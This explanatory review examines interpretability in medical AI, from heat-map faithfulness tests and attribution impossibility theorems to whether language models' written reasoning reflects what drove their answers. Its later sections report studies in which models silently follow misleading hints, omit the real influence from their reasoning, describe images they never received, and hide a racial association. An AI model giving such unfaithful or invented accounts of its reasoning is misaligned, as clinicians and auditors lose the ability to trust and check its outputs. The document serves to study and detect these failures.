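The charge applies only to people who would choose the simpler model everywhere without checking how much accuracy they would lose, so it is stronger for medical images than for tabular data, where readable models lose little or no accuracy. Patients may partly share London's priorities. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

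Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a diagnosis benefits nobody until people act on it. They draw on research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well. Aversion is most common among experts, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. All three conditions could easily hold for a specialist using a black box. If clinicians ignore the more accurate model, patients may do better with a less accurate one that clinicians use. Designers therefore have a practical reason to take clinicians' aversion into account, even if it is a prejudice.

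Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 cases of a disease. A black box flags 90 of them and a readable model flags 80. If doctors act on 80% of the readable model's warnings but only 60% of the black box's, they catch 64 cases with the readable model and 54 with the black box. If they act on 80% of the warnings from either model, they catch 72 with the black box and still 64 with the readable model. The black box catches more cases as long as doctors act on more than about 71% of its warnings. Choosing between the models therefore takes more than their accuracy or a general claim about doctors' aversion to black boxes.

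The example also leaves out false alarms. If a readable model or an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow advice, they may also follow bad advice more often, which is Ghassemi's concern. Greater use of the model is a benefit only if doctors can still reject its mistakes.

Clinicians also differ in what they want from a model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to flag suspicious areas for them to judge. The second group could tolerate more errors, but understanding why the software picked an area may matter more to them.

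The two sides are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London already calls for trials that measure outcomes in practice, which would capture the effects of clinicians' reactions as well as the model's accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard expect that some black boxes could bring substantial benefits, but they object to giving accuracy automatic priority and point to the lack of evidence that even very accurate medical models have improved patients' health. This is a serious gap in the case for accuracy when a hospital has to choose a model before anyone has run a trial, though readable models lack such evidence too.

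### Reasons that patients and doctors can use

Holm thinks validation may sometimes be enough, but not when doctor and patient have to decide together. In an example he takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can say that the model is accurate but can't say why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that the patient therefore lacks information she needs for a shared decision.

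Durán and Jongsma argue that if a model offers only one treatment, the lack of choice is what threatens the patient's autonomy. They would have the software rank several suitable treatments, and the doctor or the software explain the risks of each, so that the patient could choose according to her own values.

Evidence about outcomes might be enough for many patients. A woman deciding about surgery may care less about a model's internal features than about her chances of survival and recurrence under each option, which good outcome studies can estimate. But she may also ask whether the recommendation accounts for something unusual about her, such as a second illness or a relative's medical history. She can't learn that from validation figures for a group of patients, but she could from a readable model or a faithful explanation.

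Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that researchers can test a black box's accuracy and fairness without knowing how it works, but they worry about what happens when a doctor and a model disagree. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity more often carry a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. In a different case she might recognise the association as a mistake and keep to her plan. With a black box she could only defer or refuse, and even if she was right to defer, she would have learned nothing to use with the next patient.

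They regard this as one reason to prefer transparent models, to be weighed against any loss of accuracy. They apply it only to readable models and to explanations that closely match what the model computes. They leave open whether any post hoc explanation of a useful black box can match it that closely.

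## Do feature attributions show what the model uses?

Researchers can test whether a post hoc explanation can closely match what a black box computes, a question raised by Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu. Most of the tests concern attributions, which give each feature or pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. Suppose a heat map highlights the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray. An auditor would want to know whether the model's output depends on the letter, which is called faithfulness, and whether the letter carries any information about the disease in these data. Even if she knew both, a colleague might still misread the map.

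A good model may use a feature that by itself carries no information about the disease. Suppose a disease adds 2 units to the brightness of the lungs, while the exposure setting adds anything from 0 to 5 units to the whole image, for sick and healthy patients alike. A lung brightness of 3 could then mean a sick patient with an exposure of 1 or a healthy patient with an exposure of 3. A model that subtracts the brightness of the empty background from the brightness of the lungs cancels out the exposure and classifies everyone correctly. Statisticians call a feature like the background a suppressor. A faithful heat map would highlight it, and an auditor who mistook it for a shortcut and removed it would cause the model to misclassify some patients.

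### Maps that contradict each other

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, applied several attribution methods to one network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, to find out what it did differently for patients with multiple sclerosis. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes credit back through the network layer by layer. Its maps gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, more importance in patients than in healthy people. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a scan, gave the ventricles less importance in patients than in healthy people.

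*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) has a similar example from a chest X-ray of an enlarged heart. Of five methods from the Grad-CAM family, some partly highlighted the area around the heart, while others highlighted the lungs or the edge of the image. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often such maps disagree.

When two maps of the same model contradict each other, at least one is misleading, but you can't tell which by looking at them. The map that highlights the heart looks more plausible to a radiologist, but the model might be using the edge of the image.

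### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks can only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

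Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients, the method that DeGrave and colleagues' Expected Gradients extends to many reference images, had mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original. A viewer who looked only at the outline would have thought that the map still explained the model's output.

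The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The two looked very similar. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so a map of edges can look like a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images containing two things, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so the original failure of guided backpropagation is weaker evidence against it than it first appeared. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can change with the model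 and still highlight the wrong place.

### Tests with a known answer

Two studies of chest X-rays checked whether heat maps marked the right location by comparing them with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the disease. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) found that the maps located disease less well than networks trained specifically to locate it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) found that the maps also located disease less well than a radiologist did.

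These results are a good reason not to use heat maps to locate disease. They are harder to interpret as tests of faithfulness, because radiologists outline the disease, whereas a faithful map highlights whatever the model used. If a model detects collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them, a misleading map may match the radiologist's outline better than a faithful one, which will highlight the drains.

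Siegel and colleagues got around this problem by designing tasks in which only one part of the brain could supply the answer. They used scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British research database. A network trained to predict the volume of a particular structure, such as the hippocampus, could estimate it from the size of the ventricles, because brain measurements vary together with age and head size. The researchers therefore statistically removed the variation each measurement shared with the rest of the brain and trained networks to predict what was left. To check this, they erased the target structure from the scans, and the networks lost almost all ability to predict. Any importance a map gave to other parts of the brain was therefore an error in the map.

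Grad-CAM often failed to find the right structure, even though it had passed the weight test. LRP, with its usual settings, highlighted large areas irrelevant to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate and did best at locating white-matter lesions, whose locations vary between patients, although its maps of individual patients were less sharp for these lesions.

The ranking reversed on everyday photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the first two methods to objects with sharp edges, which brain scans mostly lack. A hospital therefore can't rely on a method's record with photographs, and presumably can't assume that SmoothGrad will work as well on chest X-rays as on brain scans. The tests show that SmoothGrad can find a brain structure that a network needs. They excluded shortcuts by design, so they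 don't show whether it would also expose a network's reliance on a scanner marker.

### Do the maps follow use or visibility?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied whether a watermark could serve as a shortcut for telling cats from dogs. They collected 4,800 photographs of each animal and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a network could use it to recognise dogs. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each animal and predicted nothing. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks from five random starting points on five different splits of the data.

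The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 on images where the watermark predicted nothing. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both. If attributions show which features are informative, they should assign the watermark much more importance in the first group than in the second.

The researchers tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP and an older gradient method called deconvolution. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending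 on the method. The difference in training between the shortcut networks and the balanced ones explained only 2% or 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained only on images without one.

An auditor learns little from a highlighted shortcut if the highlight appears almost as often for models that don't use it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a watermark. If an attribution map would highlight the watermark for 95% of models that rely on it and 90% of models that don't, seeing the highlight should raise her estimate only to about 21%.

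Clark and colleagues then reversed the stored brightness values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings usually get. This is probably because some methods multiply a pixel's gradient by its value, or by its distance from a reference image of zeros, so a pixel stored as nearly zero gets little importance however much the model depends on it.

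A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images, using 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the shortcut version of the dataset, half the animals were darkened and half the vehicles were brightened. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution, the fifth, responded to both changes mainly in the shortcut networks, as it should.

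These experiments are stronger evidence about informativeness than about faithfulness. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark as a suppressor, to work out what lies underneath it. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected their outputs and deserved some importance. The researchers also discarded the sign of each value before averaging, although in the 2018 tests the signs were the part of an Integrated Gradients map that changed with the model. They tested only one type of network, on everyday photographs, and did not test Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

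The results still matter for the COVID-19 audit. DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with a method closely related to Gradient SHAP, and the maps highlighted metal letters, which are bright and have sharp edges. The maps might have highlighted the letters even if the networks had ignored them, so the evidence that the networks used the letters comes from the letter swaps.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

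Better settings might remove a bias toward bright pixels, but one family of attribution methods has a more basic limitation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and its average output for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which developers often cite as advantages.

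The theorem concerns what happens to a prediction when one feature changes a little. An invented example shows the difficulty. A patient has a temperature of 39°C, everyone in the reference group has one of 37°C, and four models predict the risk of sepsis from temperature alone. Each model's predicted risk follows a straight line between the temperatures in the table.

| Model near 39°C | Risk at 37°C | At 38.5°C | At 39°C | At 39.5°C | Attribution to temperature |
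|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Flat | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +10 points |
| Falling | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Flat | 45% | 30% | 30% | 30% | −15 points |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the risk at 39°C minus the risk at 37°C. The first three models therefore get the same attribution, although a slightly higher temperature would raise the risk in one, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in the third. The two flat models behave identically near 39°C but get attributions with opposite signs. A clinician who read "+10 points" as "a higher temperature would mean a higher risk" would be right about only one of the first three models.

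The proof extends this trick to patients with many features by using models that depend only on temperature. Linearity and completeness then give every other feature an attribution of zero and assign the whole difference in output to temperature. Whatever the model does near the patient, changing its behavior elsewhere can give temperature any chosen attribution.

This requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the patient's value, and the reference group includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to contain the bent ones. Neural networks usually satisfy the second assumption, since a large enough network can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

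Under these assumptions, no rule for reading attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule has at least a 70% chance of flagging any model that responds to a feature, it can't guarantee more than a 30% chance of clearing a model that ignores it. Flagging models at random 70% of the time would give the same guarantees.

The theorem covers the worst case across all the models in a family, so it doesn't show that every attribution is wrong. A hospital has one particular model, which may be much simpler. If that model only adds up weighted features, attributions describe it correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes. And "+10 points" still correctly measures how far this patient's risk is from the reference group's average, though that is a different question.

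To see whether real networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets contained medical scans, and the image tests treated single pixels as features. Auditors usually ask about something larger, such as a letter or a drain, so the image results may understate how well the methods would work for them.

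*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions that have just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that credit groups of features instead of single ones. This suggests that an auditor should ask about the whole letter at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to change the feature many times and run the model again. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, they can calculate how likely the queries are to reveal an effect. Let ε be the smallest effect worth finding, δ the size of the range the auditor tests, L the fastest rate of change and n the number of random queries. The chance of finding the effect is

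1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and the test never accuses a model that ignores the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries find the effect about 92% of the time. The number rises steeply when several features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 queries give a chance of over 90%. That is practical for a computer, but the auditor has to know which pixels to change.

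### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can raise that suspicion. They planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as using a shortcut if adding that shortcut to other images changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. In the normal networks used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

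Attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and examined images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. The methods also highlighted shortcuts that normal networks didn't use, which is consistent with the later watermark results.

To simulate an auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut, the researchers compared the maps of shortcut networks and normal networks on images without the shortcut. The comparison did not reliably show which networks were defective. The maps may still be faithful, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. It can help the auditor only when the image contains the tag. She would often come across letters and drains, which are common in real X-rays, but she might never notice a slight blur.

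The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some one of two other kinds of explanation, and some only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only one kind helped, and only when the shortcuts were visible. This kind measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance.

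Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, on simple computer-generated images. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. On one image set, when tested on networks left out of its training, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. It did better than chance even on images that did not contain the shortcut.

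They also criticised the similarity score in the 2022 study. In an artificial example, maps that identified the shortcut perfectly scored 0.991 on the comparison meant to represent an unsuspecting auditor, and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. A score that barely separates these two cases can't show that heat maps lack useful information. But Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from many networks with the same planted shortcut, and a hospital that could produce such networks would already know which shortcut to look for. Their result shows that people miss information in the maps, but it doesn't give auditors a way to find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

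### A cue without a location

Researchers can discover that a model uses a cue without being able to identify it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't normally do. The networks were highly accurate, including on images from other hospitals. The researchers tested possible explanations such as body size, disease and tissue density, but none accounted for the result, and no single feature or image region was responsible. Networks could still recognise race after filters had removed much of the detail from the images.

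A heat map is poorly suited to a cue like this. Suppose the cue is present in all 49 squares of a coarse grid, and a model can recognise it from any one of them. Shapley values would give each square about 2% of the credit, so the map would be almost uniform. Covering 48 of the squares would leave the output unchanged. Even if the map did highlight one area, such as the collarbone, it would show only a location, and a radiologist could not tell from it that the model was responding to race.

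The study shows that a network can detect race, but it doesn't show that diagnostic networks use it. As in the OSCAR experiment on patients' sex, an auditor with the right records can compare a model's errors between groups without knowing what the cue looks like. A difference in errors could also have causes other than the model's use of race, such as less accurate labels for one group.

### What the defence of post hoc explanations answers

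Hatherley and colleagues know about many of these problems but still think an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They note that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons anyway. Like Holm, they compare explanations to idealised scientific models. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with heat maps than with the black box's answer alone.

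This is a good answer to Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, provided that users do better with the explanation than without it.

Comparing heat maps to idealised scientific models is a weaker answer to the tests of faithfulness. An idealised model leaves out details but still depends on the thing it describes, whereas some heat maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomised. Such a map might help a radiologist by drawing her attention to a bright spot that turns out to be a lesion. That would benefit the patient, but it would give an auditor no reason to believe that the network had used the spot.

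Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can give doctors a "functional understanding" of a black box, meaning they can predict how its output will change when the inputs change. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to do this. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee this ability for a flexible model. A developer who claims that explanations provide it for a particular model should therefore have to demonstrate it by changing the inputs and checking the predictions against the model's output.

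The defenders concede that explanations may fail to reveal shortcuts, but argue that explanations may still help doctors tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They also say that explanations are only one of several safeguards, along with information about a model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. This is reasonable for a doctor who has that information, but it doesn't help an auditor, whose job is to discover the weaknesses.

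One proposal is to combine several explanations to reduce the risk of being misled. Averaging would help if different methods made unrelated mistakes. But in the watermark experiment, all five methods gave the watermark extra importance in networks that had never learned to use it, so their average would have highlighted it too.

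## Can a language model's written reasoning be checked?

A medical language model can write out reasons before giving a diagnosis, listing the findings that support it and ruling out alternatives. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Unlike a heat map, it names the finding that supposedly mattered, and a doctor can compare each step with the patient's record.

The written reasoning is also more closely connected to the output than a post hoc explanation is. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on everything before it. If the reasoning comes first, the model computes its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the text can hold intermediate steps that the answer depends on. But the model can also reach an answer from the question alone and write steps that justify it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls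 the first case computation and the second rationalisation, and the text can look identical in both. The model computes each word through dozens of layers, and the text need not record what happens in them. Medical writing also contains sound arguments for most diagnoses, so a model trained on it can produce such an argument whether or not it used the argument to reach its answer.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls for a separate score for faithfulness, because a model can give complete and correct reasons that did not produce its answer. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

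### Changing one fact

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by changing one thing in the question and observing both the answer and the reasoning, since they can't simply compare the reasoning with the model's computation. They record the model's answer to a question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

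*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used a question about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large vacuoles full of microbes. Option A is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that explains all of these findings. Option B is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, in which white blood cells can't leave the bloodstream to reach an infection.

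Suppose a model answers A and cites the silver hair. The auditor adds a line stating that the correct answer is B, and the model switches to B, writing that repeated bacterial infections in a baby suggest a defect of the white blood cells. That is true, and a doctor in a hurry might accept it, but the infections were already in the question when the model answered A. The hint is the only new information, and the explanation doesn't mention it. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so the auditor should repeat both versions before attributing the change to the hint.

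In a hospital, the hint could be a colleague's suspected diagnosis in a referral letter. If a model followed that diagnosis without mentioning it, its answer would seem to be an independent second opinion.

Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on three commercial models from 2025, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly.

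| Model | Chose the wrong option hinted at | Fall in accuracy | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they often accept an answer stated outright in the prompt. It is more worrying that their written reasoning can omit this hint. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning about half the time, but chose the wrong option about as often as the other two models. A less obvious cue had little effect. The models did not start to favour option B when the correct answer was in position B in every worked example in the prompt.

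Another experiment in the same study is weaker evidence. The models had to attach an exact quotation from the question to each reasoning step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They take this as a sign that many steps played no causal role, but the silver hair and the vacuoles each point to the same diagnosis, so a model that used both could lose either one and still answer correctly. The researchers also report that blanking corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only eight questions, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

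### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

The hint test predates its medical versions. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested models that write a long "thinking" text before they answer. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time.

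Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 general and scientific questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers that a hint influenced, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did. So a low rate isn't inevitable, and a hospital can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

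The acknowledgment rate also depends on which text people read. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. In a related analysis of 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that 11.8% had no acknowledgment in either text. Someone who read only the final answers, as a clinician must when the software hides the thinking text, would have missed more than half of the hint-driven cases.

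These percentages depend partly on judgments about what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might lead a model to look harder at option B and find a real argument for it, in which case the text would report part of what happened. This is a fair objection to calling every explanation that omits the hint a fabrication, but an auditor still needs to know about the omitted influence.

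### Editing the clinical details

A hint is an artificial addition, so some researchers change the medical facts instead. For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues took questions from four medical test collections and reversed a symptom, changed the severity of a condition or altered the patient's age or sex. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered acetazolamide. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model gave the same answer, and its reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness.

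The study covered 14 models, and for 11 of them the researchers could check the reasoning as well as the answer. The table groups the edited questions by what changed. The study reports the 2.9% and 72.9% figures, and the other two can be calculated from its totals.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

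Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and, for 98.5% of them, agreed that the edit did not clearly make another option correct. Leaving out the new fact could also be reasonable if it was irrelevant, but not if the reasoning repeated the old fact, as it did for mountain sickness. The 16.6% may matter more to an auditor, because in those cases the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. The clinicians separately judged 75 edited questions for which the answer had changed, and both called the change harmful in ten of them. In one, changing the patient's demographic details led the model to treat a case resembling sepsis as non-urgent.

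Two further tests suggest that the reasoning contributed little. When the researchers deleted, shortened or altered steps and made the models continue from the damaged text, the median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero. When they told nine models to answer without any reasoning, median accuracy barely changed.

Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They call it "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning could still help a reader notice a mistake, but testing that requires randomised studies of physicians. Most of the models were small and every question was multiple choice, so the results may not hold when a large model writes a free-text assessment of a complicated patient.

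*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often came with less faithful reasoning than wrong ones. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed one concept at a time in 30 MedQA questions and compared each concept's real effect on the answer with the effect the explanation implied. Clinical test results often had a large effect, but the effect implied by the explanations ranged from small to large. Demographic details had little effect on the GPT models' answers, and the models' explanations implied as much, so the explanations looked fairly faithful on that point.

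### Questions without their images

Many medical models also accept images such as X-rays, so an auditor can remove the image and ask the same question. A model that relies on the image should then decline to answer or do no better than guessing.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Some of these questions describe the patient so fully that a doctor might not need the image, so the researchers picked 175 that clinicians agreed require it. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its accuracy without images fell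 to 20%. It had apparently been using familiar combinations of questions and options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is safer than guessing but scores worse.

Images raised GPT-5's score on those questions by almost 29 points. A good score without images shows mainly that answers can be inferred from the questions. The written reasoning is a separate problem, because models sometimes supported a correct answer by describing findings in an image they had never received.

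*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, describe images they were never given. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The invented findings were biased toward disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose missing scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis and a description of a mole the model never saw.

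Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and their descriptions of missing ones. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat the leading image models on new questions from the same collection, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. An explanation that mentions a shadow in the left lung is therefore poor evidence that the model used the X-ray.

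Models also differ in how they respond to an irrelevant image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, still correctly answered every question it had got right with the real X-rays, while Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose Google model, often refused to answer, saying that the image showed no chest. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used training to reduce the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the same medical type, such as another patient's scan, and the trained models also refused some valid images.

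### Finding race inside a model

An auditor can swap a patient's race in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presents each case under eight identities, which combine four races with two sexes, and keeps every other word the same. It states the race in one version and suggests it only through the patient's name in another.

Swapping can't cover every way that race enters a prediction. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) uses hospital records in which only 4.3% of the notes mention race. A model might still infer race from other details, and an auditor would have to identify those details before she could change them. Ahsan and Wallace therefore used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look inside two of Google's language models, gemma-2-2B and gemma-2-9B.

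At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in gemma-2-9B. A single number usually has no clear meaning because it helps represent many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list, h, into a much longer one, z, with about 16,000 entries called latents. It is trained to rebuild the original list as h ≈ Wz + b, where W and b are learned numbers, while keeping nearly all the latents at zero for any given word. Each word therefore uses only a few latents, and many latents come to represent something a person can name.

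People or other language models name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These names can be misleading. A public catalogue described one latent as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it activated on mentions of heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace searched for latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. The strongest had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

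To test whether this latent affected the output, they artificially increased it and let the model continue from the altered numbers, a technique called steering. They gave each model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Similar steering with latents for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt made the models state the patient's race on a separate line, but none of the reasoning gave race as a factor.

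Ahsan and Wallace regard this as a particularly clear case of unfaithful reasoning. The result is good evidence that the models contain a harmful association that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that race alone caused the change, because the same latent also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds, so steering may have directly added a suggestion of violence.

### Switching the latents off

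If a latent carries an unwanted association, setting it to zero might remove the bias. This helped in a simple task where the models invented a typical patient with a given condition. For cocaine abuse, 88% of the smaller model's patients were Black. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the latent to zero reduced it to 46%.

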